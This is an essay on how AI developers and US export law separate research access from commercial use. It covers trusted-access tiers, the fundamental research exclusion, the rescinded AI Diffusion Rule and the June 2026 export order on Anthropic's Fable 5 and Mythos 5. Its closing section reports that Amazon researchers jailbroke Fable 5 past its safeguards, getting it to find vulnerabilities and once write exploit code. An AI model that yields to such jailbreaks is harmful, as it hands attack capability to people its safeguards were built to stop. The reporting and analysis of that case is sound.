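# Research access and commercial use in AI model release: who counts as a bona fide researcher

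## What separates research access from commercial use

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The developer therefore has to choose who gets the weights and who gets only answers from a copy the developer keeps. Developers often give researchers more access than other users, and governments sometimes do the same when they restrict a technology. Research access is permission to use a model, its weights or a less restricted version of it, granted because the user does research. People usually contrast it with commercial use, which can mean use by or for a business, or use that earns money, depending on the law or license.

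A bona fide researcher is a person or organization that a rule accepts as doing real research, and each rule sets its own test. Passing that test can bring substantial benefits. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered 100,000 academics free use of its advanced models, and Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compared the package to a subscription costing $200 a month. A month later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, according to its announcement, *Expanding support for scientists*.

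Those two offers help researchers financially. With other kinds of research access, the developer switches off some of the model's safeguards, so the researcher gets answers that ordinary customers cannot buy. Much of the confusion about who counts as a researcher comes from failing to distinguish financial help from access with fewer safeguards.

### How a model reaches its users

In a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's servers. Users send it requests through a web page, or from other software through an application programming interface (API). The developer can monitor the traffic, limit the number of requests, change the rules and cut users off. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged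 the rest case by case. Developers now also add safety classifiers to their hosted models. These are separate systems that check requests and answers and block those on restricted subjects.

Classifiers get in the way of honest work because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. A question about how to exploit a software flaw reads much the same whether an attacker or a defender types it. OpenAI conceded in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Trusted access programs are a response to this problem. The developer vets users and then loosens the safeguards for them, while continuing to host the model. One example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for security professionals. Anthropic keeps records of most participants' exchanges with the model (some organizations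 have an exemption, known as zero data retention) and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The developer therefore keeps nearly all the control that comes with hosting, although it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

Sending the weights to approved applicants is a much bigger step, because the developer can still choose the recipients but has little control after the download. Shevlane wrote that an expiring license key could in theory let the developer revoke access, though less securely than a hosted service could, and that the developer would have no direct way to monitor use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable models, since researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot see them do it. She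 still thought gating was worthwhile because it slows the spread. The delay may be short. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

Anyone can download an open-weight model without approval. The developer can attach a license but cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. The remaining obstacle is hardware, since large models will not run on an ordinary computer.

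Good research often requires access that ends the developer's control over the model. A researcher who wants to know how a model works needs to inspect its internals and change them. Shevlane suggested that researchers could instead upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model, sending back only the results. He doubted that releasing a model with a part missing would stop the wrong people from using it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete system.

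A developer that sends out its model's weights needs a more accurate test for researchers than one that hosts the model. A host can close an account if it notices that it admitted the wrong person, but a developer can't take back weights it has already sent.

### Seven ways to draw the line

Rule-makers can't tell from an application form whether someone does real research, so they test for things they can check. They choose from roughly seven criteria and often combine them.

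- The person. An independent security researcher who applies to Anthropic's cyber program has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Identity verification of this kind confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. It does not show what they intend.
- The institution. For the free academic accounts, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to researchers at selected degree-granting colleges and universities "with a high level of research activity".
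- The purpose. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may do only the work described in its approved application.
- The funding. A government can attach conditions to its grants, which bind whoever takes the money and nobody else. US agencies have made little use of this for AI. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, cites an analysis by Bateyko and Levy of more than 40,000 federal funding notices, which found that agencies promoted AI but rarely used grant conditions to govern what people did with it afterwards.
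- The openness of the results. US export controls do not cover technology or software that arises from research intended for publication, a rule known as the fundamental research exclusion.
- Nationality. The same controls treat the release of restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so two students at neighboring desks can have different rights.
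- Security controls. Anthropic requires firms that break into systems with the owner's permission, to test them, to attest that they run background checks and use login methods that resist phishing.

These tests can pick out different people because companies also do research and universities also do commercial work. A drug company runs experiments, employs scientists and publishes some of what they find. A university files patents, licenses them to companies and takes on contract work whose results the client may keep private.

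Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) excludes a chemist at a drug company, since its terms rule out for-profit companies, industry research teams and contract research organizations (firms that run studies for hire). OpenAI's biology terms list the development of therapies and vaccines among the approved uses, along with "life-sciences diligence", which sounds like the work of an investor evaluating a biotech company. But OpenAI's form asks for a verifiable organizational affiliation, which an unaffiliated biologist lacks, however serious her work is.

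A company can use two definitions of a researcher in the same announcement. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reserves low-priced seats for labs led by a principal investigator (the scientist in charge) at an academic or nonprofit institution. It also offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, for which "any researcher is eligible to apply."

Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programs that offer AI access to academics, as they stood on September 19, 2026. Nine stated at least one explicit eligibility condition, but only five strictly limited eligibility by type of institution. The sample is small and mostly American, and AI models coded the terms. Still, the two coding passes agreed on the institutional limit for every program, so that count is probably sound. Most programs specified who could apply, but seven of the ten reported no measure of use or results.

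An institutional test can also pass someone whose institution has not agreed to anything. The developer verified Lavinda as a university scientist and awarded her research team a 25-seat workspace, but her US university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked, and 18 days later she had only an automated ticket and no decision on whether her team could use the product. This is one case, told by a participant.

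### Protecting revenue and preventing misuse

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few organizations could afford to run them. And a hosted service would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI later quoted the reasons about money and misuse together in a comment to a US government agency on open weights.

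Both motives gave OpenAI reason to withhold the weights in 2020, so it did not need to separate them to make that decision. They lead to different decisions once a developer starts making exceptions for researchers.

If the aim is to protect revenue, the developer wants to know whether the user would otherwise pay or might build a competing product. It can reasonably check whether the user is for-profit and whether they sell the output, limit the number of seats, and ban passing them on. The subject of the research hardly matters. A company that wrongly gets an academic discount costs the developer only some subscription fees. Anthropic's terms are consistent with this aim. A lab that no longer qualifies goes back to the standard price, and Anthropic reserves suspension for fraud and abuse.

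A developer that wants to prevent misuse needs to know what users could do with the model's answers and who else might obtain them. This justifies checking applicants' purpose, identity and security controls, and monitoring them after admission. Whether an applicant makes a profit is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A vaccine company with locked-down accounts is a safer choice than a university lab where everyone shares a password. Admitting the wrong user could lead to an attack or the creation of a dangerous organism, and charging that user later would not undo the harm.

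Anthropic's August 2026 announcement treated price and access to biology capabilities separately, even for the same labs. A verified university biologist could get a free standard seat, but Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models. Its Claude Fable models continued to block professional biology queries because of their dual-use risks. Anthropic was setting up a separate vetted program with the US government for broader biology access.

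A rule about who may use a model can also look like a ban on commercial use. By default, members of Anthropic's cyber program may work only on their own organization's systems, and a security firm needs separate approval before it serves clients. But a bank can use the program to protect a profitable business, and the security firm can get approval provided its own staff operate the model and its clients never prompt it or see its raw output. Anthropic is controlling who has access to the model, and it doesn't restrict payment for the work.

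A rule that separates research access from commercial use protects revenue if a company can gain access simply by paying the full price. If the company must still explain what it wants to do and how it secures its accounts, the rule is meant to prevent misuse.

I think a university post has advantages as a safety test, because universities can investigate and discipline their staff, and a post is harder to fake than a stated purpose. But the advantage comes from accountability, which many companies also have. A more serious worry is that the developer usually decides both who counts as a researcher and what counts as commercial use. Shevlane acknowledged the objection that developers with a commercial interest in selling AI services may not make the right decisions about access. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Non-commercial licenses on downloadable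 weights make the problem harder, because the developer cannot take back the weights once it has released them.

### From staged release to vetted tiers

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. The model was weak by present standards, but OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, a procedure it called staged release. Meanwhile, researchers could use the full model only by invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* named four partner research organizations, including Cornell University, which was studying how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. OpenAI also published a template agreement for such sharing, which it limited to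 non-commercial use even though its stated fear was malicious use. Such a limit stops a start-up from building a product, but not a propagandist, who has nothing to sell and would ignore the license. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. It released the full model in November, reporting in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean that staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

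OpenAI moved to hosting with GPT-3 in 2020. It ran a separate program for academics, which drew tens of thousands of applicants and at first admitted very few. Shevlane's 2022 paper named the general approach "structured access", meaning controlled interaction that prevents users from doing harm with a system and from getting around the controls by modifying or copying it. He did not count GPT-2 as an example, because its smaller versions were worse at everything and nothing prevented people from altering them. A year later Solaiman described a gradient of six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The choice between gated and public access was a further question. Shevlane had already mentioned offering different access to different kinds of user, and by 2026 the leading developers were doing so, with vetted tiers for biology and cybersecurity.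 Proposals have followed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would sort systems by capability, allowing anonymous use of the weakest, requiring registration and identity checks for the middle tier, and limiting the strongest to vetted organizations and purposes. The middle tier is meant for "research, development, experimentation", so it would cover both a university lab and a company's product team.

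## US export law and the exclusion for fundamental research

US export law has one of the older government tests for research. It works quite differently from a developer's eligibility form, because it depends on whether the results will be open to everyone. It makes almost no difference whether a professor or a company employee does the work.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology that leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces them. Shipping a chip to Singapore is an export, and so is emailing a design to a colleague in Seoul. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. "Technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, and a conversation or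 a look at a screen can be enough to release it. The rules treat a deemed export as going to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Green-card holders and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), distinguishes being "subject to the EAR" from needing a license. Nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin abroad is subject to the EAR, but most of it needs no license. Whether an item needs one depends on how the bureau classifies it, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If something is not subject to the EAR, the owner can give it to anyone as far as these regulations are concerned. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject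 to the EAR.

The exclusion covers only information and software. A university that ships a controlled AI chip to a partner abroad has to follow the same rules as any other exporter, even if the chip is for a project in pure mathematics.

### What counts as published

Under section 734.7 of the regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security lists ways to do this, including through open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and websites that anyone can visit. Subscriptions also qualify if anyone who wants one can buy it.

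A manuscript can qualify before publication. Authors may send a paper, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided they intend to make the information public if a journal or conference accepts it.

Whether model weights count as published depends mainly on whether the developer restricts their further dissemination. A developer that lets anyone download the weights and pass them on has published them. If it sends them only to approved applicants and forbids sharing, on a plain reading it has not published them, even if thousands of researchers hold copies. A license that permits sharing but bans commercial use is harder to classify because it restricts what people do with the weights but not who may have them.

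Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after its author posts it online. The same is true of computer files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if they are ready to load into a machine tool.

### From the 1985 directive to the present rule

The exclusion for fundamental research comes from a Cold War argument about universities. Officials in the early 1980s worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology, and some wanted tighter control over scientific exchange. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded in 1982 that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it.

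The Reagan administration relied on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189, usually called NSDD-189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies were to classify the work, and they were to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. In a statement six days later, the White House (1985) explained that the directive responded to widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain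 open scientific exchange.

Universities were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive ends with an exception for restrictions provided in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on a statute. Researchers therefore depend on the export regulations themselves for protection.

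Under section 734.8 of those regulations, technology or software that arises during fundamental research, or results from it, is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The definition of fundamental research closely follows the 1985 directive's, but adds mathematics and drops the limit to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Until a revision in 2016, the section had separate paragraphs for research at universities, federal agencies and companies. The present definition doesn't mention any type of institution or source of funds.

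A company's AI team can therefore do fundamental research. If its engineers develop a training method, intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so, the method is outside the EAR. The exclusion does not cover a university lab's contract work if the lab lets the client keep the results secret. The academic discount programs do nearly the reverse, admitting the university lab and turning away the company regardless of whether either will publish.

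### How a project loses the exclusion

A project loses the exclusion when the people running it accept limits on openness. The main ways of doing so are these:

- Keeping the results. Once "a researcher, institution or company" decides to hold technology or software as restricted or proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR, even if the work began as open science.
- Giving a sponsor a veto. A sponsor may read a paper before publication to make sure that it does not accidentally disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied. It may also check that publication would not compromise patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay. A contract that lets the sponsor block a paper because the findings are commercially awkward goes beyond both.
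- Accepting national security restrictions, such as a government right to withhold permission to publish, limits on showing unpublished results to non-citizens, or a bar on foreign participants.

When the US government funds research and bars foreign nationals from taking part, the results can still qualify for the fundamental research exclusion if the researchers have satisfied all the government's security controls and are then free to publish. A lab that signs a grant excluding foreign nationals and then lets a foreign student join has not satisfied those controls and cannot use the exclusion. A grant clause that only reminds researchers that export laws exist does not count as a specific control.

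The loss need not be permanent, because results qualify again once every restriction on publishing them has expired or gone.

The first item on that list has an odd consequence for AI safety. If a university lab trains a model, decides that its weights are too dangerous to post and gives them only to colleagues it trusts, that restriction brings the weights under the EAR. They would have been outside the EAR if the lab had posted them publicly. The lab may well not need a license, but it now has to find out whether it does.

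### The exclusion covers results and leaves out the tools

Note 1 to section 734.8(a) settles most questions about research access to closed models. The exclusion covers a project's results, but under the note it does not apply to technology or software already subject to the EAR that someone has "released to conduct fundamental research".

Without the note, a company could pass controlled software to any foreign national through a lab that planned to write a paper about it. The note refers readers to the provision on manuscripts, which lets authors share work with researchers before publication. That provision helps only if the information itself is going to be made public, so it does not cover secret software just because a lab plans to publish findings about it.

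US export law lets researchers speak freely about their own open results to colleagues of any nationality, but being a bona fide researcher does not entitle anyone to receive a controlled item. Even the most prestigious laboratory is in the same position as a start-up when it asks for one.

### A university lab and two sets of weights

Suppose a university lab in Massachusetts includes a postdoctoral researcher who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. The lab trains a language model on rented chips in the United States and plans to publish everything.

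During training, the postdoc sees the code, the data recipe and the unfinished weights. If any of this were controlled technology or source code, showing it to her would be a deemed export to China. But it arises from research that the lab intends to publish, and nobody has accepted a restriction, so it is not subject to the EAR and she can work on all of it. The same applies to a colleague in Toronto who receives a draft of the paper and an early copy of the weights. If a chip designer has lent the lab controlled technical documents under a confidentiality agreement, however, those documents are inputs to the research. Note 1 applies to them, and the lab has to check whether the postdoc may read them.

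The lab then posts the finished weights online for anyone to download and share, which makes them "published" under the EAR. A drug company and an engineer in Shanghai can both use them, and the regulations treat the two the same way.

Next, the lab wants to compare its model with a stronger one, and asks a company in California for that model's closed weights. The company agrees on the condition that the lab keeps them confidential. Sending the file from California to Massachusetts is not an export, since it stays in the country. But the weights did not arise from the lab's research and the company has not published them, so they are subject to the EAR, even though the lab is at a university and will publish its comparison. If the weights count as technology, giving them to the postdoc is a deemed export to China, and the company and the lab need to work out whether it requires a license.

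The comparison can still be fundamental research. The company may read the draft to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary details. But if the contract also lets the company suppress an unflattering result, the lab loses the exclusion for its own findings as well.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The control list had no entry written for AI model weights until 2025, when the Biden administration added one in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled advanced chips worldwide and created an entry for weights, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry applied to closed weights whose training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations, but published weights of any size were exempt.

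The bureau singled out weights because a model's basic design and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reconstruct them, which may be much easier than training new weights. Officials feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons and would support cyberattacks. They also thought that vetted organizations abroad could do a great deal of good with the same models. The rule therefore required a license for every destination, then relaxed that requirement for some. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Top-tier countries were exempt from licensing, middle-tier countries had a presumption of approval, and bottom-tier countries, including China, had a presumption of denial.

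Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, though, and this one remained law for another 18 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft of new export rules for AI hardware went to other agencies for review in February 2026 and later vanished from the government's tracking system without explanation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, confirmed that the original rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded,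 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. A company holding closed weights therefore faced a license requirement that was still law but that the agency in charge had promised not to enforce.

That ended on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed 4E091, the entry for weights. The new rule is about hardware. It requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers, anywhere in the world, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries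 under a US arms embargo. The only use that the bureau exempts in its summary of this data-center control is a commercial one. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because it thinks they pose less of a threat.

In the Massachusetts example, therefore, no entry on the list now specifically covers the closed weights. The weights are still subject to the EAR, including its general rules on destinations, recipients and uses. Export controls can also be used against a model that has no entry, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used them to force the withdrawal of two Anthropic models.

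### Whether published weights should be exempt

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights was strange because it would have covered the kind of release over which a developer has the least control. A US developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a license, or a legal exception, to send the weights to a single university in London, however well the university guarded them. The same developer could have posted the weights publicly without permission, making them available to anyone, including military laboratories in China. The bureau itself wrote that exporting an advanced model carries a risk of theft or diversion even when a vetted organization in an allied country receives it, which makes the exemption harder to defend.

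Exempting files that are already widely available makes legal sense, because export control works by screening recipients, and once everyone has a file there is nobody left to screen. That is a poor reason to exempt the first posting, when the developer can still choose whether to release the file. The bureau's treatment of firearm files shows that it can write an exception. Those files are also a fairly close parallel to model weights, since both are finished digital objects that do something when a person loads them into the right machine.

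Defenders of open science can answer with the White House's argument for NSDD-189, that American science needs the free exchange of ideas and that the country's lead in science is part of its security. The Corson study supported this with evidence that little of importance had leaked through open research. Publishing an AI model's weights has a further benefit, because it opens the model's internals to researchers whom every vetting scheme would miss, including those with no institution behind them.

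This reply is convincing for papers and methods but weaker for the weights of a very capable model. The 1982 evidence was about scientific communication, which a foreign laboratory still had to turn into a working device, whereas someone who downloads weights already has a working model. The directive distinguished research from industrial production and warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities, industry and government worked more closely together. Its preferred remedy, classification, is also little use here, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid someone to produce, and private companies pay for most of the largest models.

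The free-speech objection is a more serious obstacle to regulation. Requiring a license before someone may publish is a prior restraint, which US courts treat with deep suspicion. The export regulations already reflect this problem, since a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, while the same code on a disk can be. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about those encryption rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognized that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may have an interest in regulating those functions. Weights seem further from speech than source code, since nobody can learn an idea by reading them as a programmer can by reading a program. But a developer could reply that publishing weights is how researchers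 communicate a result, and a judge might agree.

A US rule would also leave foreign developers free to publish their own models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so a control that exempts published weights can delay the spread of a capability by about that long at most. Closing the exemption would lengthen the delay only if American developers were publishing the strongest open models. Otherwise, the bureau would face a hard constitutional case and gain very little extra delay.

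## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, including classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to invited partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. For the rest of the month, access depended first on a user's nationality and then on whether the user's employer was on a government list.

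### Three letters in eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

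Lutnick could act this fast because he used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs a license for something that needed none before. The requirement starts at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation, and the bureau does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), officials had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule. The June letter instead covered every foreign national. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licenses, but it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

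On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the export controls on Mythos 5 for the organizations named in its Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export controls.

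Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him withdrawing all the June 12 controls on June 30. Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but did not define what would count.

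### The legal basis

While the June 12 letter was still secret, Just Security guessed that it rested on a power to stop exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. That guess was wrong. Reporters obtained the letter a few days later, and Lutnick had cited two other provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

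- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

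Lutnick said the second provision arose from officials' fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order reached much further than that concern, applying equally to a Canadian student in Boston and an intelligence officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

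The emerging-technology power looks like better support for a worldwide order, but the same section of the statute requires an interagency and public-notice process. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether the department had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but the bureau does not need their sign-off for an "is informed" letter. That explains the bureau's usual practice, but not why a control on an emerging technology could skip the steps that Congress attached to such controls.

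### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions are based on the assumption that Anthropic was exporting something. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model stays on those servers.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would apply only to the foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them. The Biden-era export-control entry for closed weights had the same limit, so enforcing it would not have cut off customers.

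Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could be the export. An answer that helps a user build a controlled attack tool might count as "technology" under the EAR's broad definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help produce. Most of what a model writes also falls well outside that definition, so the government would have to defend a blanket order as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

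That leaves access itself, which Lutnick's letter treated as a "release" of the model, although Fable users never see the weights, code or design. The bureau's earlier positions are hard to reconcile with this reading. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

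The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Access can therefore eventually transfer part of what the weights contain, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with working backward from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to something like the source. An engineer can do this with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national inside the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of difficult extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

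The House has also acted as if the bureau lacks the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt. But together with the advisory opinions, it makes the department's position hard to defend.

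Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for published software. This argument is less persuasive, because if customers who prompt a model never receive it, Anthropic has not published it to them.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

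### What the order did to a university lab

If the Massachusetts lab with a Chinese postdoctoral researcher on a temporary visa had been paying for Fable 5, the June 12 letter would have let Anthropic keep serving the lab's US citizens and green-card holders without a license. Anthropic would have needed a license to serve the postdoc, or a British or Canadian student on a temporary visa. The lab's intention to publish and the quality of its security would have made no difference. In practice, the whole lab would have lost the model, as would a lab with no foreign members.

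No research exemption helped the lab, because the fundamental research exclusion does not cover the tools a project uses. The lab was in the same position as any business if using hosted Fable 5 was an export, and nobody needed an exemption if it wasn't. The lab could still publish whatever it had already found with the model's help.

If Anthropic had been able to cut off only its foreign users, university labs would instead have had to make sure that foreign postdocs did not borrow colleagues' accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies' customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Universities already have some controls of this kind. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* warns that a project may need extra review when foreign students or postdocs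 will have access to controlled technology, but adds that most university research involves no deemed exports. That system works for the occasional project with restricted documents, but it would be hard to run for a general-purpose assistant that much of the campus uses to fix code.

After the annex of June 26, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed company could now use the model, but an American professor at an unlisted university could not. Export law did not strictly require the professor's exclusion, since the June 12 letter had never required a license to serve a US citizen, but Anthropic was restoring the model only to organizations the government had approved. Most labs would not have had Mythos 5 anyway, and Fable 5, the model they could buy, stayed unavailable until July.

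There is no sign that the annex included universities for their research. Semafor mentions major companies and government agencies. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as referring to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". A university that runs a hospital might fit that description, but because of the hospital rather than its research. Even at a listed university, an exemption for "foreign national employees" would leave some doubt about whether it covered a visiting scholar or a doctoral student on a fellowship.

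Nationality was a poor test for the danger Lutnick described. It excluded allied researchers and, as Rozenshtein noted, some of the Anthropic staff who might have been needed to fix the flaw. It would also have allowed access to an American working for a foreign intelligence service. The list was a better test, because a listed employer can supervise its staff whatever passport they hold. But it included only organizations that somebody in the process had thought of, and there were no public criteria by which a small lab could qualify.

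### The evidence behind the order

The episode began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when the company ran the same tests on them, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit, even its own small Haiku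 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to keep this capability from Chinese military intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese model. The government could fairly reply that it was worried about the much stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, not these few bugs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a flaw in those safeguards might expose the stronger abilities. Anthropic says nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked them broadly, but concedes that someone probably will one day.

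Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account is hard to reconcile with an emergency order three days after launch, and the government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

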